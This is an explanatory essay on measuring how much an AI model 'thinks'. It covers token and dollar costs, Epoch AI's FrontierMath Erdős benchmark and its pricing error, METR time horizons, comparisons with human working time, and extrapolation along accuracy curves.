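A bill for using a model covers several things that the other measures leave out. Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes:

cost = p_in × new input + p_cache × cached input + p_out × output

Each p is a price per token. Cached input is text the model has processed in an earlier call, so the provider can reuse stored results and charge less. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's official price list for that model, gives $10 per million tokens for new input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output.

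If an agent reads 100,000 tokens of cached text for 10 cents and writes 1,000 tokens for 5 cents, a count of output tokens leaves out two thirds of the bill. A message between agents is billed as input for every agent that reads it.

Parallel threads also raise the bill, and the price per token reflects model size. OpenAI keeps its parameter counts secret, but it charges five times as much per token for Astra as for GPT-6 Sol, a model of the same generation. Prices include a profit margin, so the price ratio is only a rough guide to the difference in computation. OpenAI also charges a fee per call for some tools, such as web search.

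People also price their own work in money. A company choosing between a model and a mathematician can compare the two bills without knowing how many tokens correspond to an hour of human thought.

### A budget of $300 per problem

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used a spending limit in a benchmark it released in September 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the benchmark's 68 conjectures, which the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed or helped to popularise. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős' problems, chose the 68 from the 652 still open in August 2026. He chose only problems for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

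The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, and a separate program checks the proof. It works as an agent without internet access, but it has Lean, other mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. It can also delegate work to other instances of itself. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, which ends when the agent solves it, spends $300 or reaches 72 hours of working time. The program that runs the agent calculates spending from the model's usage prices, so Lean's computing presumably doesn't count toward the $300.

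The fixed budget is partly a response to Terence Tao's complaint, in a 2026 lecture, that developers often do not disclose how many attempts or how much computation a result took. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) makes the same complaint about the most impressive results from AI companies.

In Epoch's tests, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra disproved problem 74 for $218 in 15 hours and proved problem 126 for $247 in 16 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom divide $300 by the 3% success rate to get an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution.

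By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This total includes solutions from Epoch's own attempts, and many of the others came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Outside solutions do not count towards any model's score and did not have to fit the $300 limit. They could still affect future scores, because a model trained on a published proof might reproduce it for a few dollars. Epoch can correct for this by leaving out problems solved before a model's training cutoff.

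The $300 also has to pay for writing the proof in Lean, which can take more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model resolved a different Erdős problem, on distances between points, its written proof was 18 pages. A later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because a deep result that the paper could cite had to be derived in Lean. A mathematician who writes for other mathematicians does not have this expense.

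### Fourteen solutions in dollars and hours

Epoch also ran Astra on the same problems with larger budgets and varied agent set-ups. Over all its attempts, Astra solved five problems, some more than once. The table lists the solutions to each problem from cheapest to most expensive, and the last column gives each solution's cost divided by its working time.

| Problem | Attempts | Solutions | Cost of each solution | Working time in hours | Dollars per hour |
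|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | $405, $1,384 | 27, 84 | 15, 16 |
| 74 | 6 | 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 | 5, 6, 8, 12, 15, 19 | 9, 14, 19, 15, 15, 14 |
| 126 | 4 | 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 | 8, 9, 16, 17 | 19, 22, 15, 15 |
| 548 | 3 | 1 | $363 | 20 | 18 |
| 571 | 3 | 1 | $617 | 41 | 15 |

The most expensive solution cost 29 times as much as the cheapest, but the hourly cost ranged only from about $9 to $22. Together, the 14 solutions cost $4,566 and took 287 hours, an average of about $16 an hour. Within this harness, an outsider who knew either the cost or the time could estimate the other to within a factor of two.

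One would expect this from an agent that mostly writes one chain at a time. At 50 tokens a second, one chain produces 180,000 tokens an hour, which cost $9 at Astra's price, and reading would account for much of the rest of the hourly cost. The relation would not hold for a run with a different number of threads. At the same list price, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would have cost about $74,000 per clock hour. Nor would the relation hold if the service changed. OpenAI charges double for its Fast mode, so if that mode halved the time, the hourly cost would be four times as high.

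The cost and time needed to solve a problem vary between attempts, even for one model. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, but a $100 limit would have stopped four of them, and a $200 limit would have stopped two. On problem 126, a $200 limit would have stopped two of the four successful attempts. Some of this variation may come from the different set-ups. Astra's arguments also varied. Adamczewski and Bloom's preliminary view is that the six solutions to problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four solutions to problem 126 also contain three.

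However, the cost can vary widely even when the argument is the same. The two disproofs of problem 1 appear essentially identical, but one cost $405 and the other $1,384. Token counts would vary about as much, because all the costs are based on the same prices.

The table also leaves out the failed attempts. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, so the successful ones account for about 2% of the money. With failures included, each of the five solved problems cost about $44,000. As with OpenAI's work on the Millennium problems, this figure is the better guide for anyone planning a similar attempt.

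### An attempt at the wrong price

OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the benchmark, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that stopped at $300 by the harness's count actually cost $545 to $572.

Adamczewski and Bloom had kept the token counts, so they corrected the results afterwards by recalculating the cost of each attempt at Astra's real prices and accepting only solutions that cost at most $300. This removed one solution, the $405 disproof of problem 1. They did not have to repeat the run, because any attempt that failed with the larger budget would also have failed with $300.

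The agent had a tool that reported how much money it had left, but the tool undercounted spending. When the agent had spent all $300, the tool showed about $160 spent and $140 remaining. If it had shown that the money was gone, the agent might have submitted something sooner or worked differently, and this effect on its behaviour could not be corrected for.

The mistake shows that the dollar cost of a run is calculated rather than measured directly. The harness multiplies token counts by a price list, so the same run can cost $300 or $572 depending on the list. Metering Astra at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices effectively gave the two models equal token allowances, if they used input and output in the same proportions. Astra solved three problems (4.4%) under that rule and two (2.9%) under the dollar limit. Customers who want to compare what they get for the same money need a test with equal dollar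 limits, since equal token allowances compare what models achieve with the same amount of text.

The price of the stand-in model, Sol, was changing too. *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists a promotional cut on August 21 from $5 to $4 per million input tokens and from $30 to $20 per million output tokens. Astra's prices are 1.7 to 2 times Sol's old prices, depending on the type of token, and exactly 2.5 times its new ones. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the real costs were 1.8 to 2.0 times the metered costs, so the harness must have used Sol's old prices. If it had used the new prices, each unsuccessful attempt could have cost $750.

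Even the published total for the benchmark run is hard to interpret. Epoch puts it at roughly $20,000, which is close to 68 times $300. But if the 65 attempts that found no solution all ran to the metered limit, they cost at least $35,000 at Astra's real prices. The $20,000 figure appears to be the budget Epoch intended.

### Prices that change from month to month

A fixed amount of money buys more thinking after a price cut. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. A run that cost $300 the day before would then have cost $60 for the same tokens. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the cut may therefore reflect competition rather than cheaper computing.

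Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast such changes add up. They combined archived token prices with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They then fitted this equation:

log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

When time is measured in years, the price of a fixed level of performance falls each year by a factor of e^(−β₂). For models that offered the best performance for their price, the factor was 5.3 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on a set of competition mathematics problems. The 90% confidence intervals are wide, from 2.4 to 11.5 for GPQA Diamond and from 5.3 to 25.9 for the mathematics problems. The third benchmark, on software engineering, had too few models to rule out the possibility that the price stayed the same.

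If the price of solving Erdős problems followed the same trend, a solution that cost $300 in September 2026 would cost roughly $30 to $60 in September 2027. The later model would not necessarily have done five to ten times less thinking. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in price to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Competition can lower the price of a run without changing any of the four counts.

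The tokens and dollars needed for the same task can also fall at very different rates. According to Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems with known answers. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Token use fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive.

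Estimates based only on token prices can be much higher. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to counting the extra tokens that newer models write. They also found that the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. A $300 limit therefore buys more work over time at an old level of ability, while the newest models may be able to use far more than $300.

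Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied list prices from January 2025 to July 2026. The prices of individual models fell only about 7% a year. Adjusted for ability, as estimated from benchmark scores, the price per token fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. All of this decline came from new models that were better than the old ones but cost about as much.

The price of a completed task matters more for a budget, but the data on it are inconclusive. Zhu multiplied each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Depending on the method and the months covered, the adjusted price per task rose by 36% a year, more than doubled or fell by 38%, and the interval around each estimate included no change. The revised paper withdraws an earlier result on the price per task.

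The main problem was that Zhu had only one token count per model, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI used to estimate that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's results therefore cannot confirm or refute that estimate.

### Converting dollars back to tokens

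Price changes are less of a problem if an evaluator states the date and the prices used. A reader can then recalculate the cost at another date's prices or try to work out the number of tokens.

The pricing error makes this possible for Epoch's unsuccessful attempts, because each has a cost under two price lists. Let R be the metered dollars an attempt spent on reading and W the metered dollars it spent on writing. Astra charges twice GPT-5.6 Sol's old price for input, cached or not, and 5/3 of its price for output. For an attempt that the harness stopped at $300 and that really cost $545:

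R + W = 300

2R + (5/3)W = 545

The solution is W = $165, which buys 5.5 million output tokens at $30 per million. An attempt that cost $572 comes to 2.8 million output tokens. At the average of $16 an hour, these attempts would have lasted about 35 hours, so Astra would have written 22 to 44 tokens a second. This rate again suggests little parallel work.

These estimates are sensitive to small errors. If the $545 attempt had overshot its limit and stopped at $305, the result would be 6.5 million tokens instead of 5.5 million. The estimates also depend on neither model's bill including extra charges that the other's did not. OpenAI, for example, charges more for very long prompts.

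Normally there is only one price list, so a dollar total gives only an upper limit on the number of output tokens. At $50 per million output tokens, the cheapest solution to problem 74 contained at most 940,000, and the most expensive solution to problem 1 at most 28 million. The true numbers are lower by an unknown amount, because part of the money was spent on reading input. Caching makes this amount harder to estimate, since text costs ten times as much to read when it is not in the cache.

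The price list must also be the one that applied to the run. OpenAI charges half the standard rate for its Batch and Flex services, and large customers may negotiate unpublished discounts. Different companies can charge different prices for the same open-weight model on the same day. Zhu found one model with three prices at its release. An unreleased model has no list price.

A developer can avoid these problems by publishing the numbers of new input, cached input and output tokens alongside the cost. Readers could then calculate the bill under any price list, whereas they could not work out the three counts from the cost alone.

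An evaluator can also set the budget in tokens from the start. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a related benchmark of open problems in which each model gets four runs per problem, with up to a million output tokens per run. A price cut does not change this allowance. At list prices, however, a million output tokens cost $50 from GPT-6 Astra and $1.20 from GPT-5.6 Luna, so equal token budgets allow over 40 times as much spending on output from the more expensive model.

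## Comparing a machine's run with human working time

A "100-minute problem" can be one that takes a skilled person 100 minutes, or one that a machine worked on for 100 minutes. The first, human task time, depends on the problem and on who attempts it, and faster chips or extra threads do not change it. The second is the clock time of a particular run. People who discuss AI progress often slip between the two, sometimes within a single interview.

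### How human minutes became machine minutes

When OpenAI announced its IMO result in July 2025, Alexander Wei described several years of progress as a growing "reasoning time horizon". He gave about 0.1 minutes for the grade-school problems in GSM8K, 1 minute for the contest problems in MATH, 10 minutes for AIME and 100 minutes for the IMO. He wrote "for top humans" only after the first figure, but all four are human times. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Wei said that AIME allows about three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each, while the IMO allows 90 minutes per problem.

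Introducing Sequoia Capital's interview with the team, the interviewer, Sonya Huang, restated the series in machine times. She said that models had gone from reasoning about mathematics for a tenth of a minute to concentrating for about a hundred minutes, and she hoped that they would eventually reason for "thousands or hundreds of thousands of hours". Wei later repeated the human times: a couple of seconds for a grade-school problem, an hour and a half for an olympiad problem, about 1,500 hours for a year of research, and whole lifetimes for a Millennium problem. Huang then asked about increasing the model's computing time, and Noam Brown answered with the example of a model that thinks for 1,500 hours.

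The mistake is easy to miss because the machine's running time and the human's working time were similar for a while. The single-chain model that Lian and colleagues tested wrote 19,400 tokens per AIME problem, which takes six and a half minutes at 50 tokens a second. At 750 tokens a second, the same text takes 26 seconds, but students still get 12 minutes per problem.

Other evidence shows that a system's clock time need not keep pace with human task time. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before the answer. GPT-5.5 answered half of the questions that take people about three minutes. In a much longer run, OpenAI's system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium problem that Wei had estimated would take lifetimes of human thought.

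Huang's "hundreds of thousands of hours" does fit the Navier–Stokes run if we count agent-hours, which probably numbered between 380,000 and 880,000. But nobody has shown that an agent-hour equals an hour of a mathematician's work. Brown told Huang that the olympiad run also used parallel computing with "a multi-agent component", so its total thinking time was longer than the contest's clock time.

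### METR's time horizon

The time horizon, a widely quoted measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, is based on how long tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, "measured by human expert completion time", at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, cites a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This means the model should complete about half of the tasks that take a human expert that long. The model itself might take ten minutes or ten hours on such a task.

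Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and ran models on the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human task time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half. The time the model took does not appear in the formula.

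In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours but cautioned that measurements at that length are noisy (Faster, Please!, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the 80% horizon as about four hours. Those two values fit the formula with a β of about 1, which would imply 94% success on one-hour tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model with a horizon of 12 hours. That model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had little evidence of where it would start to fail.

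METR revised the measure in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

The human times remain uncertain even for longer tasks. METR's original analysis uses the average time of the people who succeeded, or an estimate if nobody did. In the reanalysis *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that an error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which the horizon doubles changed by less than 10% in every version, so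 the trend is much more reliable than any model's horizon in hours.

The human times also depend on whom METR timed. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the sample was very small and biased. Naam notes that the times are for a generally skilled programmer, and that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. At that speed, a 16-hour task would take 1.6 hours for the specialist a company would assign to it.

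Naam also compares the benchmark with tasks that researchers give to agents inside AI companies. After an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, models reached 80% success on tasks that take a human about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Naam extrapolated from general capability scores and expected a METR horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure. The speed of specialists could account for up to a factor of ten of that gap, and the rest may arise because real work is much messier than benchmark tasks.

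Even with exact human times, equal steps on the logarithmic time scale would not be equally hard for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models, where METR had assumed a straight line. The difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and outside that range it rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

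### Which human hours to count

Wei's 90 minutes per olympiad problem is an average, so it is a poor guide to how long any particular problem takes. Problem six of the 2025 olympiad counts as a 90-minute problem by this method, but Wei told Sequoia Capital that he did not think he could solve it even with months and a big hint about the main idea.

A team's person-hours can be several times the elapsed time. Five people who solve a problem together in two hours have spent ten person-hours on it. One of them working alone might have needed four hours or might never have finished.

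Failed attempts can matter as much as team size. Suppose half of the experts trying a problem solve it in six hours, and the other half give up after six. Each successful expert took six hours, but the group spent 12 hours per solution. METR ran into this difficulty when it studied a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two of the most active contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

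How long a problem has stayed open is an even worse guide. Suppose a conjecture stood for 50 years, during which five mathematicians each spent a month on it. It was open for 438,000 hours, but the mathematicians worked on it for only about 800 in total. If a machine then solves it in a day, people may have failed to solve it for half a century only because so few of them tried.

For Navier–Stokes, it is also unclear when to start counting human working time. OpenAI's agents relied on the technique of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, so a fair comparison would use the time a specialist who had read their work would have needed to finish the proof. That time is unknown because no specialist had finished the proof before the agents did.

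### Giving people and machines the same hours

An organiser can avoid estimating human task time by giving people and machines the same problems and the same time limit. Epoch AI did something close to this on March 30, 2025, in a contest announced in its *FrontierMath competition*. About 40 mathematics students and specialists, in eight teams of four or five, had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write programs, but could not use generative AI.

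Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19% of the problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the best available model on the benchmark, solved 22%. Together, the eight teams solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. Epoch AI cautions that no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects, and that people might have done much better with more time.

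The two sides did not really spend equal time. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, so it would have needed about two to eight hours for all 23 in sequence, or 20 minutes if it worked on them all at once. It had one attempt at each problem. Each team spent 18 to 22.5 person-hours, and the 35% score represents about 180 person-hours from 40 people. The model beat a team in a fraction of the time but lost to the 40 people combined, who had the same afternoon. Neither result gives a rate for converting machine hours into human ones.

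An older experiment suggests that no such rate exists. In November 2024, METR released RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended engineering tasks from machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster. It collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts and compared them with attempts by agents built on models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. When both had a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

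A conversion rate between machine hours and human hours based on the two-hour result would have predicted the wrong winner at 32 hours. The agents made quick early progress and then gained little from extra time, while the people kept improving. Agents have improved greatly since 2024, so the point where people overtook them is only of historical interest. But a single conversion rate would work only if agents and people benefited equally from extra time, and there is no reason to expect this of newer systems.

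The 32 hours in RE-Bench were a total over several attempts, rather than the length of one sitting as in an exam, and METR took the best result. Four people working separately for eight hours each used the whole budget in one working day. An agent that made 64 half-hour attempts at once could use it in 30 minutes of clock time. The experiment compared person-hours with agent-hours, which is fairer to a lone human than comparing elapsed times, but still treats an hour of each as the same amount of effort.

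Giving a human and an AI system the same time limit is a good way to test which does better by that deadline. It doesn't measure how much either one thought, and the result may not apply to other deadlines.

### Tokens as hours of speech

Another approach converts the text a model writes into the time a person would need to say it. At 150 words a minute, a speaker produces 9,000 words an hour, or about 12,000 tokens if three words make four tokens. The roughly 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes run then correspond to:

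130,000,000,000 ÷ 12,000 ≈ 11 million hours

At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 5,400 working years. The conversion helps show how much text the agents produced, since few readers can picture 130 billion tokens. A chain of reasoning also resembles someone thinking aloud, because the words come in sequence and later ones build on earlier ones.

However, the conversion fails as a measure of human thinking on problems where we can check it. Lian and colleagues' model wrote 19,400 tokens per AIME problem, which would take 97 minutes to say, but students have 12 minutes per problem. DeepSeek R1's "human time" on such problems would be at least five times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although their accuracy was similar. GPT-5.5 can answer some questions that take people three minutes without written reasoning, and for these the conversion gives the few seconds it takes to say the answer.

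One reason is that people do much of their thinking without words. A mathematician may look at a diagram for ten minutes and then say one sentence. A model that writes out its reasoning has to put most intermediate steps into text, and it often repeats or rechecks them. Using speaking speed for the conversion is also arbitrary. The Navier–Stokes text would take about 7 million hours to read at 240 words a minute, and about 41 million hours to type at 40 words a minute.

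The total also counts an idea again each time another agent writes it down. If a thousand agents independently try the same failed approach, they produce a thousand times as much speech as one agent would, though a thousand mathematicians who talked to one another might try it only once. The longest chain, generated at 50 tokens a second, has at most 16 million tokens. That converts to about 1,300 hours of speech, or eight months of full-time work instead of 5,400 years.

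### Arithmetic in the brain

FLOPs might seem to offer a common unit, because researchers have estimated how much computation it would take to match a human brain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, Joe Carlsmith discussed a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs a second. It comes from counting the signals that pass between neurons, about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ a second, and allowing 1 to 100 FLOPs to reproduce the effect of each. Multiplying by the 5,400 seconds in 90 minutes gives the computation for one olympiad problem:

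5,400 × 10¹³ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs

5,400 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs

At 50 tokens a second, a model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 10¹³ FLOPs a second (not counting attention), which is the bottom of Carlsmith's range. A single thread running for 90 minutes would therefore match the student's brain by the lowest estimate, but by the highest it would take 10,000 threads, so we cannot use this conversion to distinguish one chain of reasoning from a run as large as OpenAI's.

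The table applies the conversions to the Navier–Stokes run. The brain comparison uses the two model sizes assumed earlier, 100 billion and 1 trillion active parameters.

| Conversion | Equivalent hours for one person |
|---|---|
| One agent-hour as one person-hour | 380,000 to 880,000 |
| All tokens, at the speed of speech | 11 million |
| Longest possible chain at 50 tokens a second, at the speed of speech | 1,300 |
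| FLOPs, smaller model and highest brain estimate | 72 |
| FLOPs, larger model and lowest brain estimate | 7.2 million |

The results range from three days to more than a thousand years. Most of the range for FLOPs comes from the estimate for the brain, so that range would still be very wide even if OpenAI published the size of its model.

A better estimate would not solve the problem either. Carlsmith's figures are for the computation that would be enough to do what the brain does, which may be quite different from the number of operations the brain performs. They also cover the whole brain, including the parts that control breathing and process what the student sees. Because the same rate applies whether the student is working out a proof or daydreaming, converting the 90 minutes into FLOPs only multiplies them by a constant and adds no information about the student's effort.

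The conversion also assumes that a FLOP achieves as much in a brain as in a language model. Models of the same size differ in how much they achieve per FLOP, and a brain works by a very different method. If a run exceeded even the highest estimate for the brain by a wide margin, the calculation could still support a claim about raw computation, but not a claim that the system thought for as long as a person did.

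### Human task time beside the machine's cost

Given these failures, one can argue that the only fair comparison is to report how long people take on the task and how much the machine's run cost, each in its own units. Neither figure requires a theory of how tokens or FLOPs correspond to human thought. A particular employer can then compare the two by using the wage it pays to convert the human time into money.

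Let t be the human task time in hours, w the hourly wage, p the model's chance of success, c the cost of an attempt and k the cost of checking the result. If the attempt fails, a person still has to do the whole task. Using the model first saves money on average when:

c + k < p × w × t

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, in October 2026, the company's agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take people four to eight hours. For a six-hour task at a wage of $150 an hour, the most worth spending on the attempt and the check together is 0.35 × $150 × 6, or $315. The success rate for tasks of two to four hours was 46%, so the limit for a three-hour task at the same wage is $207. The longer tasks justify a larger budget here, even though the agents fail at them more often.

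The wage of $150 comes from METR, which used it to compare people and agents in the volunteer training project. METR's measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. The Decoder reports that a one-percent speed-up took people roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500. Six models then started from a highly optimised version and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. An agent was better value than people only at budgets below its horizon.

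The human figure in this experiment is rough because METR based it on two interviews and a language model's estimates. But the comparison included failed ideas and the computing that both sides used for experiments, which a comparison of hours would have left out. Its answer could also vary with the budget, as the RE-Bench results suggest it should.

The approach also has weaknesses. The cost of a run can fall several-fold in a year, so the result needs a date. Human task times need a description of the people, since a specialist and a generally skilled programmer may differ by a factor of ten, and of the tools they had. Epoch AI could ban generative AI for one afternoon, but it may become hard to find mathematicians whose usual working speed does not depend on such tools.

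Someone racing to publish a proof first needs to know the clock time. A time-limited contest can also be fair without an estimate of how long the task takes humans, provided its organisers report the result as a comparison at that limit.

Comparing the two works least well for unsolved problems, where people most want to know how a machine compares with them. Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra disproved an Erdős conjecture for $218, but there was no human solution to time. OpenAI's figure of millions of dollars for Navier–Stokes also has no human equivalent, and the 26 years since the Clay Mathematics Institute announced the prize are not a substitute for working hours. Researchers could start to fill this gap by asking mathematicians who solve open problems to record their hours, including those spent on failed approaches.

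## Placing an hours-long run on a minute-scale accuracy curve

People also compare hours-long runs with the shorter ones behind published accuracy curves. If a model solves 40% of a set of problems with half an hour of thinking, they may ask how many it would solve with 88 hours. The answer depends on how far along the horizontal axis the longer run falls, and on whether accuracy keeps rising that far.

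### What the horizontal axis shows

OpenAI drew attention to these curves in 2024 with a chart of how often o1 solved AIME problems on the first attempt. According to *Scaling inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the compute the model used while answering. A straight line on a logarithmic axis means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people became excited about such results because they misread the charts.

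The axis had no units, so a reader could not tell whether a point stood for a minute or an hour. A later OpenAI chart comparing o1 with o3 did not make clear which kind of compute it showed. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that it was most likely the compute used to train the models to reason. If so, a long run cannot be placed on that chart, because thinking longer about a problem does not change how much training the model has had.

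Some papers still plot scores against compute without giving units for the compute. In *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, Luong and Mirrokni (2026) plot scores on olympiad-level proofs against "Inference-Time Compute" in this way. The score rises to about 90%, but the range of compute is unknown.

Other curves count tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with much larger budgets than usual. Its FrontierMath curve runs to 10 million tokens per attempt, compared with about 15,000 on the curve Balachandran and colleagues published in 2025. The 10 million includes everything the model reads and writes.

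The axis can also show the number of answers, as when Balachandran and colleagues tested up to 256 independent attempts. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers within one attempt and plotted the share of problems solved against the number submitted. On FrontierMath, resubmitting added 6.4 percentage points, and 90% of that gain came within the first three submissions. An answer may take 1,000 tokens or 100,000, so the number of answers has no fixed relation to minutes.

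### The Navier–Stokes run on a 100,000-token curve

Suppose a curve ends at 100,000 tokens, which takes about 33 minutes at 50 tokens a second. At that point the model solves 40% of the problems, and accuracy is rising by 10 points for every tenfold increase. A straight line on the logarithmic axis then gives:

accuracy = 40 + 10 × log₁₀(x ÷ x₀)

Here x₀ is the end of the curve and x is the size of the longer run in the same unit. The table uses the figures OpenAI disclosed for its Navier–Stokes run: 88 hours, about 130 billion output tokens and roughly 10,000 agents. The last column replaces the straight line with an S-shaped (logistic) curve that has the same height and slope at 100,000 tokens but cannot pass 100%.

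| Unit used to place the run | x ÷ x₀ | Tenfold steps | Straight line | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per agent | 130 | 2.1 | 61% | 62% |
| Clock time, at 50 tokens a second | 160 | 2.2 | 62% | 63% |
| Clock time, at 750 tokens a second | 2,400 | 3.4 | 74% | 73% |
| Total tokens | 1.3 million | 6.1 | 101% | 89% |

On the straight line, the forecast from total tokens is about 40 points higher than the forecast from tokens per agent, because each tenfold increase in tokens adds about 10 points and 10,000 agents amount to four such increases. A smaller error, such as assuming 10,000 agents when the run had 7,000 or 14,000, would change the forecast from tokens per agent by less than two points.

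The forecast from tokens per agent matches the one from clock time only because the agents averaged 41 tokens a second, close to the 50 used to convert the axis. On a service that generates 750 tokens a second, the curve's 100,000 tokens would take just over two minutes, and the 88 hours would lie 15 times further to the right. The length of the longest chain is undisclosed, and neither forecast uses it.

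The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. METR (2026), in a note on measuring model ability, distinguishes straight lines on a logarithmic axis from power laws, in which each tenfold increase multiplies the score by a fixed factor. A power law with the same height and slope at 100,000 tokens would give 69% if the run is placed by clock time at 50 tokens a second, and 184%, which is impossible, if it is placed by total tokens. Power laws suit scores with no upper limit better than they suit percentages. All three shapes could fit the measured part of the curve about equally well, since they differ mainly beyond it.

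OpenAI's success cannot show which forecast was right. A curve predicts the share of many problems that a model will solve, but the run solved one problem, which OpenAI's staff had picked out along the way as the most promising. That success would be unsurprising whether the model's solve rate was 61% or 89%.

### Conditions for a valid placement

The calculation assumes that the long run differs from the runs on the curve only in length, so the model, the unit, the way of combining threads and the kind of problem all have to match.

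OpenAI's run can't be placed on an accuracy curve for its own model, because the model is unreleased and nobody has published one. A curve for an older model from the same company is a poor substitute. In Luong and Mirrokni's chart, the January 2026 version of Deep Think scores higher than the July 2025 version across the range of compute. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually pull further ahead at large budgets, where they solve harder problems and solve them more reliably, so a newer model's curve can be steeper as well as higher.

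Token counts are comparable only if they include the same kinds of tokens. The 130 billion tokens in OpenAI's run are output only, whereas McFadyen and colleagues also count input. The difference can be large for agents, which reread their earlier work at each step. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, McFadyen and colleagues estimate that a usual time limit of 3.3 hours corresponds to about 7.3 million tokens. That is over 600 tokens a second, about 12 times the 50 tokens a second at which a typical service generates output. Converting the total to time at that output speed would give 41 hours instead of 3.3.

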